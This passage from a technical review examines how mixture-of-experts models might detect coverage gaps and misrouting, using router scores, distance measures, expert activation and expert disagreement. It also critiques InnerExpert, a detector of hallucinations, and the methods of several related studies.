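Some developers add a penalty on the size of the router scores, commonly the square of their log-sum-exp, to avoid numerical problems in training. This "z-loss" is 5.95 for token 1 and 30.9 for token 2. Adding 5.56 to all of token 2's scores would remove the penalty without changing the layer's output, so training pulls the log-sum-exp towards zero on training tokens. A value far above or below zero might then indicate an unfamiliar token. But the penalty applies equally whether the experts handle a token well or badly, so a familiar kind of token with no good expert would still have a log-sum-exp near zero.

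With sigmoid gating, the level of the scores affects the output. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) defines a form in which each expert's weight is the sigmoid of its own score. The selected experts get weights of 0.88 and 0.73 for token 1, and 0.0025 and 0.0009 for token 2, so the layer adds almost nothing for token 2. Lowering the scores can therefore reduce the training loss on tokens for which the experts' outputs do harm.

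Many models lose this advantage because they rescale the weights. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes GLM-4.5-Air, which applies a sigmoid and then divides by the total over the selected experts. The weights become 0.55 and 0.45 for token 1 and 0.73 and 0.27 for token 2. Both tokens get an output at full strength, and the level of the scores controls only how evenly the experts share the weight. In such a model, training may lower the scores because one expert should dominate rather than because no expert is suitable.

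### Distance from each expert's training inputs

Mars's first signal for a coverage gap is a large distance between the input and every expert's training data. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard choice:

$$d_i(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_i)}$$

Here $\mu_i$ would be the average of the hidden states that the router sent to expert $i$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. The alarm score is the smallest $d_i$ over all experts.

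The covariance makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose the hidden state has two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A token that differs from the average by 2 in only the first component is at a distance of 1, which is ordinary, but the same difference in only the second component gives a distance of 4, which is very unusual. The distance also includes parts of the hidden state that don't affect the router's output, so it can be large even for a token that the router assigns with confidence.

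However, an average is a poor summary of an expert that handles several unrelated kinds of token. If an expert processes legal terms and closing brackets, $\mu_i$ may lie between the two groups, where there are no tokens. Tian and colleagues also found that experts' regions overlap, by an amount that varies between layers. When they compared the router's choice with alternative experts, the alternatives left only 1.2% more of a token's hidden state unexplained in one layer, but 90% more in another. Where the overlap is large, distance will be a poor guide to which expert suits a token, though it could still show that a token is unusual for the whole layer, which is enough for a coverage alarm.

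A nearest-neighbour detector measures an input's distance to the closest stored training examples rather than to an average. Storing a million hidden states with 2,048 components each, at two bytes per component, takes about 4 gigabytes of memory for every layer monitored.

### A comparison of detectors on small images

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared several of these signals with the weights of a mixture-of-experts gate. All the networks learned to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. Ray tested how well each signal separated new CIFAR-10 photographs from three kinds of unfamiliar image: photographs of house numbers, pictures from 50 CIFAR-100 classes (such as flowers and fruit) that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise.

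The mixture used ResNet-18, a standard image network, to feed five small experts. All five ran on every image, and a linear gate weighted their outputs. The mixture's alarm score was one minus the largest gate weight. The figures are AUROC values.

| Signal | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Gate weights of the mixture | 0.721 | 0.644 | 0.749 | 0.705 |
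| Largest class probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Log-sum-exp of class scores | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Variance across five networks | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's combined method | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

The gate weights did badly even on noise, which every other signal detected more easily. This agrees with the argument that a gate's weights reflect a choice among experts and give little information about whether any of them fits. But Ray didn't test the log-sum-exp of the gate's scores. The 0.880 comes from the class scores of an ordinary network without experts, and is only slightly higher than the 0.867 from that network's largest class probability. The test also doesn't show how well the mixture's own class probabilities would have done, so part of the gap between 0.705 and 0.867 may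 come from the difference between the networks.

Ray's method also uses the Mahalanobis formula, so the low result for that distance doesn't rule out distance measures in general either. How one prepares the hidden states evidently matters as much as the choice of formula. Ray's method takes features from two depths of the network, scales them to a fixed length and fits the distance to the result. A small classifier then combines the distance with two other measures. Ray considers the scaling crucial because a single direction accounted for 54.9% of all the variation in early experiments, but none of the reported variants removes only the scaling. With features from only one depth, the method still averaged 0.927.

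These results come from experiments with five experts that always run and ten classes of tiny images, and the comparison is based mostly on one random seed. The signals could rank differently in a language model with thousands of sparse experts.

### The strength of an expert's response

An expert's internal activity might show whether it suits a token. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, removed the router and used this activity to choose the experts. Every expert starts to process the token, the layer measures the length of each expert's intermediate vector, and only the experts with the longest vectors finish the computation. The idea is that a long vector means the token matches features the expert has learned. Language models with 700 million to 4 billion parameters performed better with this design than with ordinary routers.

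Starting every expert is expensive. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, measured 1.6 times the training hours and 1.3 times the memory of an ordinary mixture. Their alternative keeps the router and trains it to agree with the experts' activity. They treat each row $w_i$ of the router's matrix as a stand-in for the tokens that go to expert $i$, add a little noise to get $\tilde{w}_i$, and feed it into the first matrix, $W_g^j$, of every expert $j$:

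$$M_{ij} = \|\tilde{w}_i W_g^j\|$$

The noise is small enough to keep each stand-in closer to its own row than to any other. The coupling loss is then

$$L = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \big[\max(M_{ij} - \alpha M_{ii}, 0) + \max(M_{ji} - \alpha M_{ii}, 0)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the requirement is. Each stand-in should excite its own expert more than any other expert, and each expert should respond most to its own stand-in. Suppose there are two experts, $\alpha$ is 1, and the values are $M_{11} = 3$, $M_{12} = 2$, $M_{21} = 4$ and $M_{22} = 5$. Expert 1 responds more strongly to expert 2's stand-in than to its own, by 4 to 3, and this is the only violation. The loss is 1/4.

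The loss added 0.2% to 0.8% overhead in training and none when using the model, because it needs only $N^2$ activations however many tokens are in the batch. In a model with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, it raised scores on all eight benchmarks listed by 0.4 to 2.2 points. MMLU, for example, rose from 63.2 to 64.6. Making experts as specialised as possible isn't best, since the strictest settings of $\alpha$ gave smaller gains.

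These results support using activation strength to choose between experts, but neither study tested whether weak activation in every expert indicates an input that no expert fits. A monitor could check for this with little extra compute in an ordinary model, since the selected experts already compute their intermediate vectors. It would compare each vector's length with the usual range for that expert, after correcting for the length of the hidden state $x$, because doubling $x$ doubles $\|x W_g\|$.

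The signal would probably miss Mars's misleading inputs. In the artificial data that Chen and colleagues analysed, an expert responded just as strongly to a familiar signal in a foreign example as in one of its own. The coupling loss may also make an expert's activity less useful as a check on the router. If training makes the two agree, a token that the router sends to the wrong expert will tend to activate that expert strongly too.

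### Experts that estimate their own uncertainty

*MoGU* (2025) forecasts time series with experts that each output a prediction and a variance, which is the prediction's expected squared error. The mixture weights each expert by the inverse of its variance. If one expert predicts 10 with a variance of 1 and another predicts 16 with a variance of 2, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the combined forecast is 12. Variances of 100 and 200 would give the same weights and the same forecast. As with the softmax, the weights reflect only which expert is better, so a monitor needs the variances to detect that both are poor.

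Predicted variances have an advantage over softmax scores because a suitable training loss ties their absolute size to the size of the expert's errors. An expert that predicts a variance of 1 but is usually off by 10 incurs a large loss. This loss is only computed on the training data, though, so an expert may still predict a small variance for an input unlike any it was trained on.

Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, addressed the problem of level with a stored reference. Their whole-model experts are 17 time-series encoders, which turn measurements into vectors and which they trained separately on recordings of sound, human movement, torque or oil temperature. Each encoder keeps a range of plausible values for its weights. Sampling from this range several times gives slightly different vectors for the same input, and the average spread of these vectors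 is the encoder's uncertainty $U_m$. The router divides the uncertainty on new data by the same encoder's uncertainty on its own source data:

$$r_m = \frac{U_m(\text{new data})}{U_m(\text{source data})}$$

It selects the encoders with the lowest ratios and weights them in proportion to $1/r_m$. Two encoders with ratios of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and so do two with ratios of 5 and 15. The ratios still distinguish the two cases. If every encoder is at least five times as uncertain as it was on its own domain, there is good reason to suspect a coverage gap.

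On seven new datasets, this method forecast about as accurately as one that selected encoders by the distance between simple statistics, such as averages and autocorrelations, but its uncertainty estimates were better. Its 90% prediction intervals contained 89.0% of outcomes, against 82.3% with distance-based selection. The two methods both selected and weighted encoders differently, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. The router always selects a fixed number of encoders, however high their ratios are.

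The method chooses experts once for a whole dataset and has to run every candidate several times. Doing this for each token in each layer of a language model would use far more compute than the sparse routing saves. Sampling only the selected experts would use less, and dividing by a stored reference takes almost no compute. The same division would also work for activation lengths and distances.

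### Routers that can choose nothing

Mars argues that the router has no way to indicate that no expert is appropriate. Some architectures come close to providing one. *AdaMoE* (2024) adds null experts, which do no computation, to those the router can choose from. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a large language model with "zero-computation experts", which return their input unchanged. The router selects a fixed number of experts, so fewer real experts run when it selects more of these.

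Both designs aim to save computation on tokens that need little. In LongCat-Flash, empty experts lowered the loss for the same average amount of computation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise describes the goal as giving less computation to easy tokens and more to difficult ones. A token sent to an empty expert is therefore most likely easy. But the router might send both a word that is obvious from its context and a symbol that no expert can interpret to empty experts.

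*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) goes further by giving each expert its own learned threshold. An expert whose internal response falls below its threshold contributes nothing, and no top-k rule or softmax forces a choice, so an input may activate no experts. But the thresholds also determine how often each expert runs, so an inactive expert again doesn't necessarily mean a poor fit.

One measurement suggests that the number of active experts is a poor guide to a token's difficulty. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) let this number vary and sorted tokens by the model's loss. Tokens with medium loss used the most experts, and the hardest tokens used somewhat fewer. Tokens near the start of a text also used more experts than later ones. A low count could therefore mean that a token is very easy, very hard or late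 in the text.

Choosing no expert in one layer also doesn't stop the model from answering. The residual stream carries the token to the next layer, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next word.

### Training for gaps and boundaries

Mars's own proposals would train a system to recognise these cases directly, and each needs examples that ordinary training text doesn't label.

Mars's coverage penalty applies when all of the router's scores fall below a threshold $\tau$ but the routing is still confident. A softmax router can evade this threshold because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the routing. If $\tau$ is 0, for example, token 2 from the start of this section incurs the penalty. Mars intends the router to respond by making the scores more equal, but it could instead add 7 to every expert's bias, which raises token 2's highest score to 1 and leaves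 every output of the layer unchanged. Mars gives no formula, so it is unclear whether training would produce this shift, but a smooth version of the threshold would reward it. Fixing the overall level of the scores with a z-loss, or replacing the scores with a distance, would make the penalty harder to evade.

The router can learn about gaps from the penalty only if the training data include some. The closest established method is outlier exposure, which the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on an additional set of foreign examples so that their energy scores move away from those of familiar inputs. In a mixture of experts, the experts would have to stay frozen on these examples while the router learns from them. Otherwise the experts would also learn to predict the examples, which would then no longer be gaps.

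Boundary-aware calibration trains the experts themselves to spread out their probabilities on misleading questions from outside their domains. For a computer-science expert, Mars suggests questions about biological neural networks, social networks and fishing nets. This requires knowing each expert's domain and writing misleading examples for it, which is feasible for a handful of whole-model experts. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts across its layers, and few of them are likely to have a subject for which anyone could write such examples.

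Mars also cites a finding that fine-tuning a whole network, compared with training only a final layer, raised accuracy on familiar data by 2% on average but lowered it by 7% on unfamiliar data. He concedes that standard fine-tuning might damage the ability he wants to preserve.

Mars's meta-expert, a separate classifier for the whole system, takes as input either the query's embedding (a vector that represents the text) or the candidate experts' outputs. Its training data need labels for ordinary cases, boundary cases and coverage gaps. When it detects a gap, the system could abstain or use a general model. Because the meta-expert is separate, one can retrain it without changing the experts, and it needs only one set of labels rather than one per expert.

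Ray's final classifier is a small-scale analogue. It has two hidden layers, takes three measures of familiarity as input, and was trained to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and noise. Ray states that the realistic foreign examples were important, and that AUROC on new house numbers fell from 0.916 to 0.891 without them. But in his results table, the figure for house numbers after training on noise alone is 0.922, and 0.891 is the figure for the CIFAR-100 classes. The average over all three tests barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.938. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that carefully chosen foreign examples help, although random noise is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for misleading text.

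Developers could also use labelled boundary cases, such as questions about fishing nets with correct answers, to train the model to answer those questions. Teaching experts or a meta-expert to flag such questions is worthwhile only if the training also helps them flag misleading questions that nobody thought to collect. A fair test would keep whole topics out of training, for example by training on "net" and "network" and testing on "transmission", which has different meanings in epidemiology and finance.

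### Misleading inputs that lie close to the wrong domain

Mars himself raises the most serious objection to distance. Misleading inputs cause errors because they resemble the wrong domain, so they lie close to that domain's training data and look familiar. His example of a coverage gap, the question about network effects in economics, might well lie near the data of both the networking expert and the graph-theory expert. He relies on disagreement among the experts to detect the inputs that distance misses.

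In Ray's results, too, inputs that resembled the familiar images were harder to detect. The nearest-neighbour method scored 0.991 on noise but 0.849 on the CIFAR-100 classes, which, like the familiar images, are real photographs of objects. A score of 0.849 is still far better than guessing. The CIFAR-100 photographs were not selected to mislead the network, so the score for deliberately confusing inputs would probably be lower.

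Distance to an average can also hide a difference that a trained classifier would find. Suppose the hidden states of computing questions and fishing questions differ mainly in one component, which is usually slightly positive for one group and slightly negative for the other. Both groups would be about equally far from the computing average, but a meta-expert trained on labelled examples could learn to use that component. Training on contrasting pairs, as Mars proposes, would enlarge such differences in the hidden states, which would help the distance measures too.

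The layer at which a monitor measures distance also matters. The routes for different senses of a word diverge increasingly after the first layers, so the hidden states must differ there too. A monitor that measured distance only in the first layer, before the model has used much of the context, could miss a difference that is clear in later layers.

None of these replies works once the hidden state no longer contains any information about the correct sense. A meta-expert that reads the original text through its own encoder could still catch the error, unless it misreads the text in the same way.

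## Measuring disagreement among experts

Mars relies on disagreement among experts to catch misleading inputs that look familiar, because their outputs may conflict even when a question is close to their training data. Measuring disagreement requires at least two outputs for the same token, a way to compare them and a rule for weighting the experts. These choices determine how much compute the measurement takes and how to interpret the result.

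### Which experts to run

The layer already computes the outputs of the selected experts, so comparing those outputs takes very little extra computation. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang et al., 2024) lists the dimensions of DeepSeekMoE, which selects six experts per layer. With those dimensions, running the six experts takes about 52 million multiplications per token, and comparing every pair of their outputs takes about 43,000, less than 0.1% as many.

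Comparing the selected experts' outputs doesn't show what an unselected expert would have contributed. In the four-expert layer from the first section, expert C scored only 0.1 below B but never ran, so its output can't be compared with those of A and B. Running the next-highest-scoring experts as well would provide their outputs, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B, running eight extra experts per layer doubles the expert computation, and running all 128 multiplies it by 16. Mars acknowledges that extra experts may require too much computation for real-time systems.

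His condition that the experts have comparable router scores also rules out comparisons between experts with very unequal scores. This makes sense, because an expert that the router ranks hundredth has learned almost nothing from similar tokens, so its output is close to arbitrary. He also leaves out experts whose scores are all low, and attributes their disagreement to a general lack of knowledge. That rule is hard to apply to a softmax router, because its scores have no fixed overall level.

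Mars does not define "comparable". One possible rule is to include every runner-up whose score is within a set distance of the lowest selected score. If the 128 scores in a Qwen3 layer were independent draws from a bell curve, a distance of a tenth of a standard deviation would include one or two runners-up on average, and half a standard deviation would include about eleven. The amount of computation the check requires therefore depends heavily on the distance chosen, and nobody has yet justified a choice. The condition should also apply among the selected experts, since the top expert often has several times the weight of the eighth.

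### What to compare

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to compare the experts' output vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, which is useful because Lo and colleagues found that the routers of Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE usually select experts whose output vectors are longer. The distance between vectors would partly reflect that difference in length.

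Experts can output very different vectors and still lead to nearly the same prediction. Suppose the residual stream in the last layer has two components, which become the scores for the next words "server" and "trawler". One expert would add (1, 0) to the stream and another would add (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If the stream already contains (5, 0), the model gives "server" a probability of 99.8% with the first expert and 98.2% with the second. If the stream contains (0, 0), the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The expert vectors are the same in both cases, but the choice of expert changes the most likely word only in the second.

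Herbst and colleagues use an intermediate option, the logit lens, which multiplies an expert's output by the model's vocabulary matrix to find the words it makes more likely. Two experts disagree if they promote different words. Herbst and colleagues apply the lens only in middle and late layers, where hidden states line up better with the vocabulary. The lens leaves out the rest of the residual stream, so it would not distinguish the two cases above. It also takes a lot of computation. For an output with 2,048 components and a vocabulary of 100,000, it needs about 205 million multiplications per expert, four times as many as running all six DeepSeekMoE experts in a layer.

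The most direct comparison completes the forward pass under several routes and compares the next-token predictions. If $R$ routes give the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_R$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$J = H\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p_r\Big) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} H(p_r)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction. The divergence is zero if all the routes predict the same thing, and at most $\ln R$. In the example, it is 0.003 when the stream contains (5, 0) and 0.11 when it contains (0, 0).

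Yoon and colleagues ran most of this computation for their 32 alternative routes, but they scored each route by the actual next token, which is not available to a live monitor. The divergence between the predictions can be computed without that token. Substituting a whole route of $k$ experts and recomputing the weights, as they did, would probably work best, because running a single expert at full weight would give later layers an input unlike the weighted sums they received in training.

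A change in the last layer affects only the step that turns the stream into word probabilities, but a change in an earlier layer requires rerunning every layer after it. The table shows the approximate amount of computation each comparison needs for one token in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Comparison | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Vectors of the 8 selected experts | Almost none |
| Vectors of the 8 selected and 8 runners-up | Expert computation doubles |
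| Vectors of all 128 experts | Expert computation rises to 16 times the usual amount |
| Predictions after swapping one expert in the last layer | One expert and one vocabulary step |
| Predictions after swapping one expert in each layer, one layer at a time | About 24 forward passes |

### Why experts' vectors normally differ

The experts in a layer are trained to produce a useful sum, so their outputs can differ simply because they divide the work. Most vectors also look unrelated by chance, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

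Lo and colleagues measured how similar experts' outputs are. They ran each model normally and stored the output of every layer. They then fed each stored output into the next layer with all its experts switched on and recorded each expert's output. Because every layer received its normal input, the extra experts in one layer did not affect the next.

The three models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, differ greatly. In DeepSeekMoE most similarities were near zero, though they were much higher in the last layer. In Grok-1 they were high for every token examined, even though the experts' internal weights had almost nothing in common. Mixtral lay between the two, with relatively low similarity in layers 22 to 27 and many values above 0.8 in the last two layers. A detector that flagged any similarity below a fixed threshold would flag DeepSeekMoE almost constantly and Grok-1 almost never.

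Mixtral's selected experts also tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the rest. A monitor that compared selected experts with runners-up would therefore measure lower similarity even on ordinary tokens. It would need a separate baseline for those comparisons, ideally one for each pair of experts in each layer. A layer with 128 experts has 8,128 pairs, and some will rarely have comparable scores.

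Other researchers treat low similarity between experts as desirable. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) averages the cosine similarity between all the experts' outputs and interprets a low value as good specialisation with little redundancy. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) adds a term to the training objective that pushes experts towards orthogonal outputs, meaning outputs at right angles to one another. In a model trained that way, an alarm based on low similarity alone would flag nearly every token, though an unusual drop below the normal level for a given pair of experts might still be informative.

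### Scores that mix disagreement with the router's confidence

Many disagreement formulas weight each expert by its router weight, which lets the router's confidence into the result. The clearest example comes from InnerExpert, a detector of hallucinations that Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, built from a model's internal signals. Its similarity score for a token in one layer is

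$$\phi = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} g_i\, g_j \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the output of expert $i$. The double sum includes the cases where $i = j$, so it compares each expert with itself. Those comparisons always give a cosine of 1 and contribute $\sum_i g_i^2$, which is large when one expert has most of the weight.

Suppose two experts' outputs are at right angles. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $\phi$ is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. With equal weights, it is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$. The experts disagree equally in both cases, and the score differs only because the router was more decisive in the first. Leaving out the self-comparisons and rescaling corrects this:

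$$\phi' = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} g_i\, g_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i \ne j} g_i\, g_j} = \frac{\phi - \sum_i g_i^2}{\big(\sum_i g_i\big)^2 - \sum_i g_i^2}$$

| Weights | Cosine between outputs | Published score $\phi$ | Corrected score $\phi'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | −1 | 0.64 | −1 |

The published score is higher for two unrelated outputs with unequal weights (0.82) than for two partly similar outputs with equal weights (0.75). It is 0.64 for exactly opposite outputs if one expert dominates. The correction requires only the published score and the router weights, so anyone who has stored both can apply it without rerunning the model.

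The correction also ensures that identical outputs score 1 whatever the total weight of the selected experts. Fonseca and colleagues define the weights by a softmax over all the experts, so the weights of the selected ones can sum to less than one. If they sum to 0.5, identical outputs score only 0.25 without the correction.

The same difficulty affects a measure based on variance. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, work with experts that are small add-on modules for fine-tuning a language model. They calculate how far the experts' outputs spread around their weighted average $\bar{e}$ and divide by the outputs' average squared length:

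$$D = \frac{\sum_i g_i \|e_i - \bar{e}\|^2}{\sum_i g_i \|e_i\|^2}$$

If the weights sum to one and all the outputs have the same length, $D$ equals $1 - \phi$. Saliencro and colleagues intend $D$ to catch tokens on which the router is confident but the experts conflict. However, the measure is weakest on these tokens. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $D$ is only 0.18 for outputs at right angles and 0.36 for exact opposites.

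Their performance figures also need independent confirmation. One standard fine-tuning method, DoRA, beats another, LoRA, by exactly 0.6 percentage points in all 16 comparisons (two language models on eight benchmarks each). Differences between separate training runs would normally vary from one benchmark to the next.

Mars's condition reduces the problem of unequal weights. If $k$ experts have exactly equal weights that sum to one, the self-comparisons add $1/k$ to every token's score and do not change the ranking. A monitor could keep the two quantities separate by selecting experts with similar router scores and then comparing their outputs without weights.

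### InnerExpert

InnerExpert is the most direct test so far of whether such signals are useful in language models. For each generated token, it calculates router entropy and the similarity score in each layer. It also keeps a running total of each expert's contribution to the answer and uses two measures of how evenly the contributions are spread across experts. Another signal measures how varied each selected expert's outputs have been so far. InnerExpert adds two signals that exist in any transformer, one from the hidden states and one from attention, and passes all of these to a small classifier.

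Fonseca and colleagues applied this to OLMoE and Google's Gemma 4 26B. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts in each of 16 layers, while Gemma selects 8 of 128 in each of 30 layers and also has a shared expert. For OLMoE, the classifier receives 1,360 numbers per token. Only 16 of these measure expert similarity, one per layer, while 1,024 are running totals of expert use.

#### What the labels record

The training questions came from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events. Each model answered 2,318 questions from 2024 and 2025 twice, once with a passage of evidence in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the evidence, labelled whether the answer contained unsupported content and listed any unsupported phrases. Fonseca and colleagues labelled every token that overlapped one of those phrases as hallucinated. One person checked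 200 answers and agreed with GLM-5.1's label on 86.5% of them.

These labels record whether the evidence supports an answer, which can differ from whether the answer is true. For a question about who was named Director of the Year at a film festival, the evidence mentioned "the 'Barbie' director" without naming her. Gemma answered "Greta Gerwig", and the judge marked this correct answer as hallucinated.

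The labels are even weaker evidence about misrouting, because nobody tested whether other experts would have given a better answer. Perhaps no expert could have helped with a question about an event after the model's training. That would be a failure of coverage in Mars's terms, but the labels don't distinguish it from a failure of routing or an error in another part of the model.

The labels also depend heavily on whether the prompt contained evidence. The judge marked 85.4% of Gemma's answers as hallucinated when the prompt contained no evidence, and 13.3% when it did. For OLMoE, the figures were 99.7% and 66.2%. A detector that used only the presence or absence of evidence would have an AUROC of 0.86 on Gemma's training answers and 0.80 on OLMoE's. Copying from a passage and recalling from memory probably produce different internal activity, so InnerExpert may partly detect whether the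 model is copying or recalling.

The five test sets were 365 RealtimeQA questions from the first half of 2026 and 200 questions each from SQuAD, TruthfulQA, NQ-Open and FreshQA. The main text describes the last three as having no evidence, but the appendix lists equal numbers of answers with and without evidence in all five. Fonseca and colleagues do not report separate results for the two kinds of answer, which would show how much of the performance comes from the presence of evidence.

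#### Results for whole answers

The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinations, averaged over the five test sets. "Answer" refers to whole answers and "token" to individual tokens.

| Signal | Answer, OLMoE | Answer, Gemma | Token, OLMoE | Token, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 | 0.442 | 0.437 |
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 | 0.574 | 0.446 |
| Effective number of experts used | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.675 | 0.602 |
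| Entropy of expert use | 0.613 | 0.884 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.722 | 0.605 | 0.551 |
| Output entropy | 0.381 | 0.604 | 0.639 | 0.541 |
| All signals, XGBoost classifier | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| HaluNet, no routing signals | 0.851 | 0.901 | – | – |

Expert similarity does not work consistently. Fonseca and colleagues don't state whether they counted high or low similarity as the warning in this comparison, but either choice fails on one of the models. Reversing the signal would raise OLMoE's result for whole answers from 0.397 to 0.603 and lower Gemma's from 0.717 to 0.283. Gemma's result also changes direction between whole answers and tokens. The self-comparisons in the formula may partly explain this inconsistency, and the corrected score might do better or worse.

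Router entropy is hardly better than guessing at detecting hallucinated answers on OLMoE, and on Gemma those answers tended to have lower entropy, not higher as expected. The Gemma result fits Mars's claim that a router can be confident when the answer is wrong, but it could equally reflect the difference between answers given with and without evidence.

Answer length is another possible explanation for some of the results on whole answers. Fonseca and colleagues scored each answer by the mean or the maximum of its token scores, and for each signal they reported whichever worked better. The maximum tends to be higher for longer answers, even if the scores are random. In that case, a 20-token answer would have a higher maximum than a 2-token answer 91% of the time. In the published examples, Gemma often gave only a name or number, such as "Queen Mary 2", when it had evidence, and wrote full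 sentences when it did not.

Length also affects the signals based on expert use. A two-token answer can use at most 16 of Gemma's 128 selectable experts in each layer, while a 20-token answer could use all of them. This might explain why the entropy of expert use reaches 0.884 for Gemma's whole answers but only 0.591 for its tokens. A baseline using only answer length would show how much length affects these results, but the study doesn't include one.

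How the signals combine layers also matters. If $u_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the running total, the effective number of experts is $1/\sum_i u_i^2$. InnerExpert also uses the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_i u_i^2$. Within one layer, the two measures rise and fall together, so they would rank tokens identically and have the same AUROC. On OLMoE's tokens, however, their AUROCs were 0.675 and 0.561. The difference must come from how Fonseca and colleagues combined the 16 layers into one score, which they do not explain.

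#### Whether the routing signals add anything

Combining all the signals works much better than expert similarity alone. With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, InnerExpert reached 0.882 on OLMoE and 0.912 on Gemma. HaluNet, a detector based on word probabilities, output entropy and hidden states, reached 0.851 and 0.901 without routing signals. If routing signals account for the whole difference, they add 0.031 on OLMoE and 0.011 on Gemma.

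Even that is uncertain, because the two detectors also use different classifiers and different information from the hidden states. HaluNet had no public code, so Fonseca and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description. On Gemma, the other four classifiers they tried with InnerExpert's signals scored between 0.862 and 0.896, all slightly below HaluNet. The OLMoE results also depend on few grounded answers, only 19 out of 400 on both TruthfulQA and NQ-Open.

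Training the same classifier once with every signal and once without the routing signals would show what the routing signals add. Fonseca and colleagues report no such comparison in the main text or the appendix. They tested each signal alone, but this cannot replace the comparison, because a signal that is useless alone may help in combination, and one that works well alone may repeat what another signal already provides.

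The results for individual tokens are lower but more relevant to routing, which happens token by token. XGBoost reached 0.736 on OLMoE and 0.753 on Gemma, and logistic regression, a simpler classifier, did slightly better on OLMoE at 0.762. HaluNet gives only one score per answer, so it can't be compared here. On OLMoE, the effective number of experts reached 0.675, higher than output entropy, the best single non-routing signal, at 0.639. The effective number tends to grow as an answer gets longer, so part of its advantage could come from a token's position in the answer.

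InnerExpert needs only one forward pass, but a much slower one. Generating 100 tokens took 3.1 times as long with OLMoE (3.5 seconds instead of 1.15) and 2.5 times as long with Gemma (9.4 seconds instead of 3.8). HaluNet added only about 10% to the generation time. Computing expert similarity alone should be much faster than computing the full set of signals, because comparing the vectors of experts that have already run involves little arithmetic. A monitor would still require changes to the model's software, because standard implementations return only the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

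### Vision systems with complete predictions

In some vision systems, each expert is a whole model that makes its own prediction, so disagreement is much easier to interpret. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues studied systems that assign every pixel of a traffic scene to a class such as road or tree (*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025). They trained one expert on city scenes and another on motorway scenes. A gate, which acts as the router, weights the two experts' class probabilities, and both experts always run.

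They compared three measures. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the combined prediction. Mutual information subtracts the experts' average entropy from this, which leaves the part due to disagreement. In its weighted form, it is

$$\mathrm{MI} = H\Big(\sum_e w_e\, p_e\Big) - \sum_e w_e\, H(p_e)$$

where $w_e$ is the gate's weight for expert $e$ and $p_e$ is that expert's prediction. With equal weights, this is the same as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Expert variance, the third measure, is the average squared difference between each expert's probability for a class and the combined probability $\bar{p}$:

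$$\mathrm{EV}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \big(p_e(c) - \bar{p}(c)\big)^2$$

Suppose there are two classes. In the first two rows below, one expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. In the third row, both experts give each class a probability of 0.5.

| Experts | Gate weights | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Expert variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
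| Conflicting | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Conflicting | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Both undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

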